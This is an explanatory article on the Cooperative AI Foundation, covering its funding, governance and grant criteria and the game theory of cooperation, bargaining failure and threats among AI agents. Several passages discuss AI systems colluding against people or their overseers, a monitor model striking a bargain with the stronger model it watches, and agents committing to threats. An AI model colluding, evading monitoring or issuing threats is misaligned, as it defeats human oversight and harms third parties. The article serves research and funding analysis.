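# How the Cooperative AI Foundation Funds Long-Horizon Research on Cooperation and Conflict Among AI Systems

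## The Cooperative AI Foundation, its money and the problem it studies

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a British charity that funds research on how AI systems deal with one another and with people whose goals differ from theirs. Researchers call this field cooperative AI and include in it the use of AI to help people cooperate. For example, two companies may each use a program to negotiate a delivery contract with the other, and neither company controls the result alone. The foundation says on its website that it prioritizes improvements over the next ten to twenty years or longer. It uses "advanced AI" to mean both today's best systems and the more powerful ones it expects in that period.

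### Founding, money and board

The Cooperative AI Foundation grew out of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that AI researchers treat cooperation as a subject in its own right. GovAI, the research centre that Allan Dafoe then directed, credits the paper with leading to the foundation's creation in a summary of the same title. Dafoe and five co-authors announced the foundation on 4 May 2021 in a *Nature* commentary, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". An archived foundation page names the backer as the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, which committed 15 million dollars.

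That nonprofit became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures. Its concerns include conflict involving AI, the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. It made about 30 million dollars in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*.

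The charity depends almost entirely on this one donor. In 2023 Polaris Ventures provided £1,948,409 of its £1,970,726 income, as that year's share of a four-year commitment (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023*, 2023). The following year's share was 3.0 million dollars, again nearly all the income. The charity spent £1.73 million in 2024: about £1.03 million on research grants and PhD fellowships, £380,000 on a staff of six, £250,000 on events, and the rest on smaller items (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, 2024). The events include a summer school for newcomers and a retreat for senior researchers. The foundation also runs contests, publishes an online curriculum and takes part in policy consultations, such as the one on the European Union's code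 of practice for AI.

Two of the five founding trustees remain: Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who has chaired the board since May 2025. The other three were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly. The Charity Commission's official register entry, *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, lists three newer members: Thore Graepel, also of Google DeepMind; Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures; and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister. Trustees set the strategy and decide on grants above £50,000, while senior staff decide on smaller ones. For several years a managing director and a research director led the staff jointly. In September 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker, from the UK AI Security Institute,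 would become the first chief executive in October.

### Two faithful agents and a bad outcome

The *Nature* commentary opens by criticizing how AI researchers frame their problems. In the passage reprinted in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*, the textbook problem is a solitary machine in a world without other agents. Most headline results from research on several machines came from backgammon, chess, Go and poker, games in which one side can gain only what the other loses. The commentary predicted that AI systems would soon meet in traffic, markets, e-mail and cybersecurity, where interests overlap. It also said that skill at cooperation was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). Much of the case for a separate funder depends on that judgement.

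A small example shows what could go wrong. Two farms draw on the same groundwater, and each farmer hands control of their pump to an AI agent. The farmer is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. Each agent can hold back or pump freely. The table gives the season's earnings, with farm A's first.

| | B holds back | B pumps freely |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A pumps freely** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

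Suppose A's agent considers only farmer A's earnings and calculates perfectly. If B holds back, A earns 3 by holding back and 5 by pumping. If B pumps, A earns 0 by holding back and 1 by pumping. A earns more by pumping either way, so its agent pumps. B's agent makes the same calculation, and each farm earns 1 when both could have earned 3. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. A farm that switched to holding back would earn 0 instead of 1. None of the other three outcomes is an equilibrium. This situation is called the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the best-known social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does.

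Both agents understood and served their owners' interests, and more faithful agents would have pumped just the same. Alignment research, which tries to make an AI system do what its principal intends, therefore does not solve this problem. Dafoe and colleagues call coordination between one person and one machine "vertical" and coordination among several principals, each with preferences that count, "horizontal". They consider horizontal coordination the core of cooperative AI. Multi-agent safety is a related term for the study of harms that arise from interactions among AI systems, including systems that are safe on their own.

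Designing agents to care about the neighbour too would move the dilemma from pumping to the choice of agent. If both agents maximised the two farms' combined earnings, both would hold back, because holding back raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other agent holds back, and from 2 to 5 if it pumps. But a farmer with such an agent earns nothing if the neighbour's agent is selfish, and so has a reason to buy a selfish one.

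### Four elements of cooperative intelligence

Dafoe and colleagues sort the abilities that would help the farmers into understanding, communication, commitment, and institutions, in which they include informal norms. They illustrate each with a simple game.

Understanding means taking account of what others want, believe and are likely to do. In one of their examples, a researcher will work on either of two problems as long as a colleague joins in, but the colleague strongly prefers the first. If the researcher does not know this, the two may choose different problems and both lose, even though their interests do not conflict.

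Sometimes the parties know each other's interests and still need to communicate. Two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 1 to each, or go after hares, worth 0. A hunter who waits for the stag alone loses 1.2, so waiting is worthwhile only if the hunter thinks the other is at least 55 per cent likely to come, and two cautious hunters may settle for hares. Saying "stag" can solve this, because a speaker who expects to be believed does best by following through. Talk helps the farmers much less, because a farmer can promise to hold back and still earn more by breaking the promise.

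Researchers are therefore interested in commitment, which means binding oneself to a future action in a way that others can believe. Suppose A's agent commits to hold back if and only if B does. B then gets 3 by holding back and 1 otherwise, so B holds back. The hard part is making the promise credible, which people do with contracts, reputations and sunk costs.

Institutions can change the game. A water authority that fined free pumping more than 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the neighbour did. Repeated dealings can have a similar effect without an authority. Suppose that after each season there is a probability δ of another, and that each agent holds back until the other pumps, and then pumps every season after that. Lasting cooperation earns 3/(1 − δ) on average. Pumping now earns 5 at once and 1 in each later season, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) on average. Cooperation earns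 at least as much when δ is one half or more. Permanent pumping is still an equilibrium, however, so a long future makes cooperation possible without ensuring it. Norms help the parties settle on the better equilibrium.

An agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat, and one that understands others well can deceive them. Dafoe and colleagues raised this danger in 2020. The foundation responds by seeking what it calls differential progress, which means advancing abilities that mostly help cooperation faster than abilities that are equally useful for deception or coercion. It is less clear whether researchers can separate the two in practice, because commitment and understanding are themselves on the list of cooperative abilities.

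Cooperation can also benefit those who cooperate while harming others. If the two farms were sellers and "holding back" meant keeping prices high, the numbers in the table could stay the same, but customers would be paying for the sellers' restraint. This is collusion, cooperation among AI systems that harms others or that their overseers do not want. Because of this risk, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) wrote in its strategy that it seeks to "control" cooperation, and avoided the word "encourage".

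### The settings and the machines

Both the farmers and the sellers are in a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Such settings are the norm. Dafoe and colleagues point to a standard classification of games with two players and two choices each, which yields 144 distinct games based on how the players rank the outcomes. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Yet when they traced citations, they found that around 10 to 15 per cent of machine learning papers' references to multi-agent work were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. The figures are rough because they sorted the papers by keyword, but the gap is wide. Part of the reason is that pure conflict is mathematically convenient. In a two-player game of pure conflict, a computer can efficiently find a solution that guarantees a player a minimum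 result against any opponent. Mixed-motive games offer no such general guarantee and often have several equilibria.

The research the foundation funds uses two main kinds of AI system. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers train several systems in a shared environment. Each learns by trial and error to earn more reward, which changes the conditions under which the others learn. Two such learners in the groundwater game would probably drift towards pumping, because pumping brings more reward at every step. The second kind, the language-model agent, is a large language model given tools, memory and a goal so that it can act over many steps. Before it interacts with any other agent, it has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about bargains, promises and betrayal.

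Language models make it more pressing to distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. A language model may be able to explain the farmers' predicament perfectly and still pump. The Cooperative AI Foundation's published grants cover both kinds of system. A 2021 grant to Oxford supported machine learning among several agents, and a project at the University of Washington and Berkeley that began in 2023 studies both the cooperative abilities and the tendencies of language models.

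### What the foundation leaves out

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) outlines the limits of the field the foundation funds. The foundation will generally not consider work on aligning one artificial agent with one human principal, even though that pair technically makes two agents. It also doesn't see its field, which it summarizes as "AI for cooperation", as necessarily including "cooperation for AI", or work that helps people cooperate to build AI. For example, an agreement among AI companies about safety testing might matter a great deal and still fall outside the field.

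Research on agents that all share one goal is eligible but ranks low, because the foundation believes the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives. Warehouse robots owned by one firm can get in one another's way, but they have no reason to bluff. The call also gives coordination between self-driving vehicles as an example of an application too narrow to be of much interest to the foundation. This is a shift in emphasis from 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues used self-driving cars as their main near-term example.

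The foundation funds work on aligning AI systems with several principals and leaves the single-principal case to others. A Harvard project on its list, for example, tries to align an AI system with a whole group of people, using methods that include voting. The foundation also avoids the single-principal case because it looks for counterfactual impact, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. A company that sells an AI assistant already has a motive to make the assistant obey its customer, but it has less of a motive to care how the assistant treats other companies' customers.

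### A small circle

The foundation's advisers are often people it has funded. Vincent Conitzer, an adviser, heads the Carnegie Mellon laboratory that received the first major grant, of 500,000 dollars. The foundation's backer promised the laboratory another 3 million dollars directly, according to the foundation's *Announcements*. Two other advisers, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, each led or co-led a funded project, as did Akbir Khan, a listed affiliate. All four grants began by 2023, when the foundation was still planning its official adviser posts for 2024, so the overlap may be due more to grantees becoming advisers than to advisers winning grants.

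Advisers had real influence over later awards because in 2024 they sat on the committee that made final recommendations to the trustees. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* moved that task to staff and kept the advisers for expertise and oversight. Advisers, affiliates and contractors may still apply for grants. The foundation says that it manages conflicts of interest under its policies and that external reviewers "play an important role" in assessing such applications. The audited accounts for 2023 and 2024 report no related-party transactions. This offers some reassurance about the trustees but little about advisers, because the category mainly covers trustees, managers and those close to them.

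The donor also has close ties to the foundation. Clifton works for Macroscopic Ventures and sits on the board that sets the strategy for spending its money. Macroscopic Ventures also invested in two early funding rounds of Anthropic, whose chief executive was a trustee of the foundation until March 2025.

None of this is evidence of a bad grant, and a young field has few experts to choose from. But reviewers who know the subject well and have no tie to the foundation must be hard to find. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the foundation's main survey of the dangers, has more than forty authors. They include the foundation's research director, its present chair, five of its seven current advisers and at least seven researchers who had held its grants.

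## Why fund research meant to pay off in ten to twenty years

The Cooperative AI Foundation says on its mission page that it prioritizes improvements over the next ten to twenty years, or longer, "that would have been unlikely without our support". Long-term research is more likely to need that support. Companies will pay for research that improves next year's product, so a charity that funds the same research changes little. They have much less reason to fund work that matters only once many powerful AI systems with different owners bargain with one another.

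Like a growing number of philanthropic organisations, the foundation chooses projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance means the work is likely to make advanced AI more cooperative for everyone's benefit, so a result that impresses specialists can still rate low on importance. Neglectedness means nobody else is likely to do the work. If several groups are racing to solve a problem, one of them will probably succeed without the foundation's money. Tractability means the area lends itself to progress. The foundation adds that nobody can reliably predict which research will matter, and it leaves some room for curiosity and luck.

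The mission page is undated, but its text seems to date from about 2021, since the foundation still calls itself new and promises details of its calls for proposals. The page was still online in late November 2026, next to news of that year's PhD fellows and some placeholder Latin. The statement is better evidence of how the foundation began than of how it would choose between grants today.

The foundation repeated the general idea in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, where Tilli (2025) wrote that its interventions "typically take years to pay off" in measurable terms and that many of the projects it had funded were still running. This is reasonable for a charity less than four years old. The early signs of success were therefore of another kind. For example, 74 per cent of those at the 2024 summer school reported more motivation to work in the field. That figure does not measure how long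 it takes for funded research to make AI systems safer in practice, which is the time to payoff that matters here.

### Why capable agents might fight

This reasoning assumes that failed cooperation among advanced AI systems would be very harmful. Jesse Clifton, the trustee who works for the foundation's donor, has made the fullest argument for that assumption. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. "Transformative" AI would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton argues that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable. Machines may also bargain differently from people, because they may be able to make credible commitments,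 rewrite themselves or build successors, and model one another. Clifton thinks the stakes justify starting research now, although nobody knows when such systems will arrive or what form they will take.

It is not obvious why capable agents would fight, since war destroys things and there should be some settlement that both sides prefer. Clifton takes the answer from the political scientist James Fearon, who studied the same puzzle for states in 1995, and develops it in a later post.

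Suppose two countries claim the same gas field, worth 100 to either, and each leaves the bargaining to an AI agent. If they fight, each side loses 20 and the winner takes the whole field. Agent A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, and agent B puts its own at 0.7. A expects 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 from fighting, and B expects 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50. Neither will accept less than it expects from fighting, so together they demand at least 110 of a field worth 100, and no split satisfies both. If they agreed that A's chance was 0.6 and B's was 0.4, A would expect 40 from fighting and B would expect 20. Any split that gave A between 40 and 80 would leave both at least as well off as fighting.

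In general, a deal exists when (*p* + *q* − 1) × *d* is no more than 2*c*, where *d* is the value of the field, *c* is each side's cost of fighting, and *p* and *q* are the chances of winning that A and B give themselves. A deal can still exist when the agents are somewhat overconfident, but in the first case the left side is 50 and the right side is 40, so they are too overconfident for one.

Greater capability need not always raise the expected loss from conflict. Under the formula, if more destructive weapons raised each agent's loss from fighting to 30, the same overconfident agents would demand only 50 and 40, and they could settle. Fighting would do more damage if it happened, but a deal would be easier to reach.

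Agents can also fight without being overconfident. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes a trade-off between risk and reward that arises when one side has private information. Suppose B is either weak, with a 0.4 chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 0.7 chance, and only B knows which. A weak B will accept 20, while a strong B insists on 50. If A offers 50, B accepts either way and A keeps 50. If A offers 20, it keeps 80 when B is weak. When B is strong they fight, and A, with a 0.3 chance of winning, expects only 10. If A thinks B is 60 per cent likely to be weak, the low offer earns 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 52 on average. A rational A with accurate beliefs therefore makes the low offer, accepting a 40 per cent risk of war for an expected gain of 2.

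A strong B would like to prove its strength, but a weak B would also claim to be strong, and real proof might reveal a secret weapon or a vulnerability. Clifton suggests that AI systems could get around this by making copies of themselves that inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein is less hopeful about conflict between AI and people, and thinks information failures are especially likely there because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot see how the systems work inside, and the two sides analyse information differently.

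Agents with full information may still fight if they cannot commit to an agreement. Suppose nobody can divide the gas field. The agents could run a war simulator that both trust and give the field to the simulated winner. If they agree that A has a 0.6 chance of winning and B has 0.4, the simulation is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 20 more for each than a real war. But if B loses the simulation, it gets nothing and can still expect 20 from fighting, so the simulation can prevent a war only if B can commit in advance to accept the result. Similarly, a country that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack now because the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

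### Demands that do not fit together

Better commitments would solve the problem of the draw but create another. In the earlier case, where both agents know that A would win with probability 0.6, any share for A between 40 and 80 is at least as good as war for both, and each agent wants the end of that range that favours it. A might irrevocably commit to demanding 75, because B should prefer the remaining 25 to the 20 it expects from fighting. B might do the same with a demand for 55, because that leaves A with 45, which also beats war. Either demand would succeed if the other agent hadn't committed, but together they add up to 130 when only 100 is available, and neither agent can back down.

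Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each gains by visibly throwing out the steering wheel before the other. The advantage of going first can produce a race to commit. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni describes how two AI systems might both lose such a race. Each locks a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Verifying the other's move takes time, so both commit before either learns what the other has done.

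One possible solution is an escape clause, under which an agent demands 60 per cent unless it finds that its rival has already made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni argues that the agent may prefer to leave the clause out, because a rival who sees it can exploit it by demanding more.

DiGiovanni's own proposal is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, A and B could keep their demands of 75 and 55 but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. Failure would then be worth 60 to A and 40 to B on average, compared with 40 and 20 after a real war. They would not have to agree on which split is fair. But making failure less harmful tempts each side to demand more than before, so each will join only if it trusts the other not to.

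### Would capable agents settle by themselves?

AI agents that can fight a ruinous war may also be able to avoid one. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni call this idea the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, and credit the name to Dafoe. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with broadly human capabilities. If the hypothesis is true, the foundation is paying people to do work that later AI systems will do much faster.

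In the debate that followed Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy also thought that any sufficiently capable AI might automatically be good at coordination, but added that nothing guaranteed it. Even DiGiovanni, whose research aims to make advanced AI systems use safe Pareto improvements, agrees that they will probably do so by default.

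Clifton answers mainly with an argument about timing. An agent may need a long time to build a successor that rivals can inspect, and it may not dare to take that time during a race for power. Early systems may also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves or examine a rival's inner workings. Clifton suspects that, however capable agents become, some may be so complex that others can learn how hard they would fight only by running simulations that take a lot of computation. Transparency also cannot fully solve the problem of the two locked demands, since agents must sometimes commit before they know what others will do.

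DiGiovanni adds that an AI system, or a person supervising it, might make a crude early commitment that rules out better methods later. Progress in other subjects may also not carry over to careful reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining.

These replies are plausible, but they make the research valuable mainly after AI systems can do great damage and before they can bargain well. They offer little support for work that will be ready only after that period. This reading fits Clifton's practical suggestion that researchers write an "overseer's manual" on the kinds of reasoning about commitments that people should encourage or discourage in their AI. The manual would have to keep early systems from making disastrous binding commitments before they had thought further, but it would not have to solve bargaining theory.

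### Alignment first

Other critics accept that conflict among AI systems could be serious but would spend the money on aligning individual systems. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this case in the same 2020 debate. He argued that AI systems that competently pursue goals nobody wants could do great harm, and that giving developers better control over those goals reduces the danger directly. He saw several default ways to handle many users and systems once AI does what its users want. AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements, and existing institutions could use AI to coordinate. He asked which remaining dangers technical research could address.

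Andrew Critch, whose essay had started the debate, took nearly the opposite view. Critch scored ten research areas on how much they would help prevent AI from causing catastrophes as bad as human extinction. Critch gave preference learning, in which an AI system infers what a person wants, 1 out of 10 because companies already have strong incentives to develop it. The foundation leaves out work on one AI and one principal for a similar reason. Critch expected more of the danger to come from many systems and many institutions interacting, even when each system served its user well.

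This gives the foundation only partial support. Critch shared its view of the problem but put multi-agent reinforcement learning, one of its main research tools, near the bottom. Critch rated the area 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, because much of the research would simply help companies deploy fleets of machines. Computational social choice, which includes the study of voting rules, got 7, and accountability and interpretability each got 8. Critch also scored how neglected each area was, and expected the score for multi-agent reinforcement learning to fall from 4 out of 10 in 2020 to 0 in 2030. Critch described all these scores as entirely subjective.

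Alignment may not be enough to prevent conflict. In the groundwater example, two faithful agents produced a result that both farmers disliked. Clifton and colleagues look for larger cases, in which AI systems try to do what their overseers want but still fight a war that none of those overseers would endorse on reflection. This could happen if developers settled on a design that cannot make credible promises, if an AI unintentionally distorted its overseers' judgement, or if a catastrophe left the overseers unable to correct an AI that had misunderstood them. Torges (2021) likewise argued in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that aligning the systems does not sufficiently address the risk and that people cannot safely leave the solution to the systems themselves.

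DiGiovanni gives an example in which a sensible alignment rule backfires. Developers forbid their AI from changing its values without human approval. A war then kills everyone who could give that approval, and the AI can no longer adopt a harmless change that would have protected it from threats. The scenario is unlikely, but the developers could have prevented it by adding one more clause to the rule.

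Conflict research might also help where alignment fails. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) examines this possibility, among others. For instance, training that rewards an AI for beating its opponents may teach it to accept losses in order to hurt them. Developers might be able to remove that incentive early even if they never gained full control of the AI's goals.

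The remaining disagreement is about amounts. Rohin Shah, who summarized the debate for a newsletter on alignment, had put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10 per cent if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing. He was also much more optimistic than Critch about how governance would turn out by default. Sammy Martin, later one of Clifton's co-authors, asked Christiano why anyone should put all their hopes on plan A when plan B was relatively neglected. Christiano replied that he was not proposing that, and was trying to understand why anyone would think plan B much more important even before considering neglect.

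Because the foundation's budget is small, it does not have to win that larger argument. The relevant comparison is with spending the same sum on alignment research, whose results AI companies also want for their own products.

### Too late, or done by AI

Research that takes ten years is of little use if the decisive period comes in three years. *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very powerful AI, addresses a general form of this problem. It considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, it estimates leverage, meaning how much good a given use of money or effort would do if that date were right. It treats the likelihood of each date separately.

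Strategies that take a long time to pay off are most valuable if advanced AI arrives late. Forethought's examples include outreach to students and building an AI safety community in China. Forethought also concludes that people and money should aim at different dates. For preventing an AI takeover, experts who can start work now probably have the most leverage if advanced AI arrives soon. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because they need time to build organisations and train researchers before they can spend large sums well.

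Forethought supports this with rough estimates of how good the future would be if AI did not take over. Its two estimators put that value 29 and 54 per cent higher for an AI transition in 2035 than for one in 2027, mainly because they think a sudden transition is more likely to concentrate power in very few hands. They also put it 93 and 58 per cent higher for 2035 than for 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the short timeline highest. The figures are therefore weak evidence, but the observation that money takes time to spend well does not depend on them.

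This is moderately encouraging for the foundation. Ten to twenty years from its start in 2021 is 2031 to 2041, a range that includes 2035. Forethought also names threats as one way a future without an AI takeover could still go wrong, and it tentatively favours timelines of about 2045 for work on improving such futures. However, leverage is only one part of the calculation.

Funders of long-horizon research need a forecast of when AI will automate its own research, and a preference for neglected work is no substitute for one. For example, a funder might have to choose between two projects that start at the end of 2026. One needs eight years, and is worth nothing if AI automates its own research by 2027 and 100 if that happens in 2035 or later. The other is ready within a year and is worth 50 in either case. If the chance of the 2027 date is 40 per cent, the slow project is worth 60 on average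 and is the better choice. If the chance is 60 per cent, the slow project is worth only 40, and the funder should choose the quick one.

AI may also do much of the research. Forethought expects that a slower transition would raise the chance of a long period in which funders could employ many human-level AI researchers. A charity that expected this would have a reason to save some of its money. The Center on Long-Term Risk already plans to leave some of its less urgent theoretical questions to AI assistants, and it is building a benchmark to find out which tasks it can hand over. It expects bottlenecks because people may struggle to judge the quality of an assistant's conceptual work, and because the assistants may lack the training data and tedious groundwork that automation requires.

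The group reported in April 2026 that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material. This was an informal impression, and newer models may already be better. A more lasting reason to do the research now is that some decisions will be made before AI assistants can help with them. If developers or early AI systems can make commitments that rule out better bargaining, somebody has to identify those commitments beforehand.

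That reply favours research with quick results. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes a first report on whether today's models will make such unwise commitments. A developer could use the findings on its next model. Such work no longer depends on a long horizon, so the objection that it will come too late doesn't apply.

### Skills that also serve threats and collusion

Research on cooperation could make matters worse even if it is finished in time. Critch thought the most promising work in multi-agent reinforcement learning was on cooperation between separately trained agents in competitive settings, because it might prevent destructive conflicts between fleets of AI systems. But the same work could help those fleets collude and exclude people, until machines that cooperate faster and better than people gradually replaced them. Hammond and colleagues count collusion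 as one of the three main ways groups of AI systems fail, along with miscoordination and conflict.

Kosoy made the related point in 2020 that if individual AI systems are badly aligned, it may be better for them to be bad at coordinating. Forethought thinks the most workable protections against a takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and constrain stronger ones. These protections would fail if the monitor could strike a dependable bargain with the model it watches.

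Threats are different because a partial improvement can do more harm than none. Clifton warns that making commitments more credible could encourage agents to commit to threats more often, increasing total losses. Suppose an agent can commit to doing 50 units of damage unless its target pays 30, and carrying out the threat costs the agent 10. A target that can verify the commitment pays, but one that can't verify it assumes a bluff and refuses, so the agent carries out the threat.

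| Chance that the target can verify | Agent's expected gain from threatening | Does it threaten? | Average destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2 | No | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | Yes | 30 |
| 100% | 30 | Yes | 0 |

At 20 per cent verification, making the threat is not profitable. At 50 per cent it is, and half of the threats end in a combined loss of 60. With perfect verification, the agent never has to carry out the threat, although the target gives in every time. Research that raised verification from 20 to 50 per cent would therefore succeed technically but lead to much worse outcomes.

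The Cooperative AI Foundation uses a test of differential progress, which asks whether a project advances helpful skills more than dangerous ones. A project could qualify even if it advanced some dangerous skills a little. Commitment can be used in helpful or dangerous ways, so a funder has to look at each design and can't approve or reject commitment research as a category.

Surrogate goals are one design that seems to pass. An agent with a surrogate goal treats a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as a threat to what its principal values. If the harmless goal counts slightly more, a blackmailer has a reason to threaten it instead. The blackmailer can extract about as much as before, so neither side gains bargaining power. If the talks fail, the blackmailer carries out only the harmless threat. In the middle row of the table, the average destruction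 would fall from 30 to 5, and the remaining 5 is the blackmailer's own loss.

The foundation has not shown that it can apply its test reliably. It acknowledges that researchers still need to define cooperative skills fully, so it has no measure of the ratio it wants to improve. A funder also has limited control over who uses a published result. The Center on Long-Term Risk will by default keep its new benchmark private rather than offer it to AI companies as a training target, because better conceptual reasoning could serve other purposes too. That precaution is easier for a research group to take than for a grantmaker. Differential progress is a good reason to reject some projects, but for many others the foundation has to rely on its reviewers' judgement.

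### A shorter timetable in 2026

In a 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (deadline 27 April), the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that AI had progressed rapidly since 2021 and that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected. It added that its activities, research priorities and even its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might need to change.

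The older research can still be useful even though agents arrived earlier than expected. Researchers can now test ideas about bargaining on agents that people use, which could shorten the time to payoff. But the early arrival changes the case for choosing projects for their long-term benefits. Some of the interactions the foundation wanted to prepare for are no longer distant, and companies that sell agents have a commercial reason to study at least the failures that annoy their customers. The foundation may have to look for neglected work on failures that harm people other than those customers.

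The advertisement was for a leader to shape the organisation's direction over the next five years. The statement about ten to twenty years stayed on the website.

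## The Carnegie Mellon grant: game theory for advanced AI agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, $500,000 from 2021 to 2025, helped Vincent Conitzer, who came from Duke University, set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the foundation, the lab's task was to create foundations of game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The lab also runs workshops, an online seminar series and a visitor programme.

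The grant was one seventh of the $3.5 million promised to the lab. The foundation's own backer provided the rest directly and could presumably have paid for the whole lab, so it is hard to see what difference the foundation's share made.

### Agents that can be copied, simulated and read

Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student and the lab's assistant director, set out the lab's research agenda in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023). They begin with two AI agents that each supply one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent earns the service's quality, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one or 2 if the parts are equal.

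If both choose 7, each earns 9. An agent that drops to 6 earns 10, which gives the other a reason to drop to 5, and this continues until both choose 0, the only equilibrium, where each earns 2. Each agent's goal is almost what people want from it, yet together the agents deliver the worst possible service. The bonus looks large on a scale of 7, but the agents also end at 0 on a much longer scale, where the bonus is small by comparison.

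Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that repeated dealings, which could sustain cooperation between the two farms, are enough. Some games, such as their example of nuclear war, happen only once. Cooperation in repeated games can also collapse abruptly. In earlier experiments on social networks, Conitzer and a co-author found that a gradual change in conditions could switch a whole group from cooperation to defection.

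The lab is betting that software offers other remedies. Standard game theory describes players who decide independently and cannot see how the others make decisions. These assumptions fit people fairly well but can fail for AI agents. Two customers may use copies of the same agent to bargain with each other, so the agents' decisions are not independent. An owner can also publish an agent's source code, and anyone who has the code can run the agent in a trial before dealing with it.

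Running a trial with a copy of the other agent can be enough to change the outcome. Suppose agent A can give agent B 10 dollars, the money triples, and B can then return any part of the 30. A selfish B would keep everything, so A gives nothing. But if A can first run a copy of B, then B cannot tell whether the 30 dollars are real. If B is in the trial, returning 15 will persuade A to hand over the real money.

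B then has to estimate the chance that it is in a trial, which is surprisingly difficult. Suppose A runs one trial half of the time. B might put the chance that A runs no trial at one half. Or it might answer one third, because B faces the choice twice if A runs a trial and only once if A doesn't. Philosophers call this the Sleeping Beauty problem and have not settled it. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that, roughly speaking, either answer can lead to good decisions if the agent combines it with the right decision theory.

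### Programs that read each other

To show what readable code could do, Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with 10,000 dollars to give. Each fund values a dollar spent on climate change at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town at 3. In the simplest case, neither cares about the other's town. If both give locally, each gets 30,000 units of value. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, because it also values the other's gift. If one gives locally while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both funds give locally.

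Now each fund submits a program that receives the other program's source code before choosing where to give. One simple program compares the two codes, gives to the climate if they are identical, and otherwise gives locally. If both funds submit it, both give to the climate. If one fund switched to any other program, its partner's program would give locally, and the fund that switched could get at most 30,000. The pair of programs is therefore an equilibrium, which researchers call a program equilibrium. The idea dates from 1984, long before the grant.

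It is also fragile, since one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. In an interview (Filan, 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*), Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He remembered the winner as a program that contained those words but defected anyway.

Later researchers wrote programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. One type cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, two such programs will cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a system can prove that a statement is true if provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it is provable,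 both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes it true. The system can verify that reasoning, so by the theorem the statement is provable, and both programs cooperate. By the same reasoning, two programs that defect whenever they can prove the other defects will both defect.

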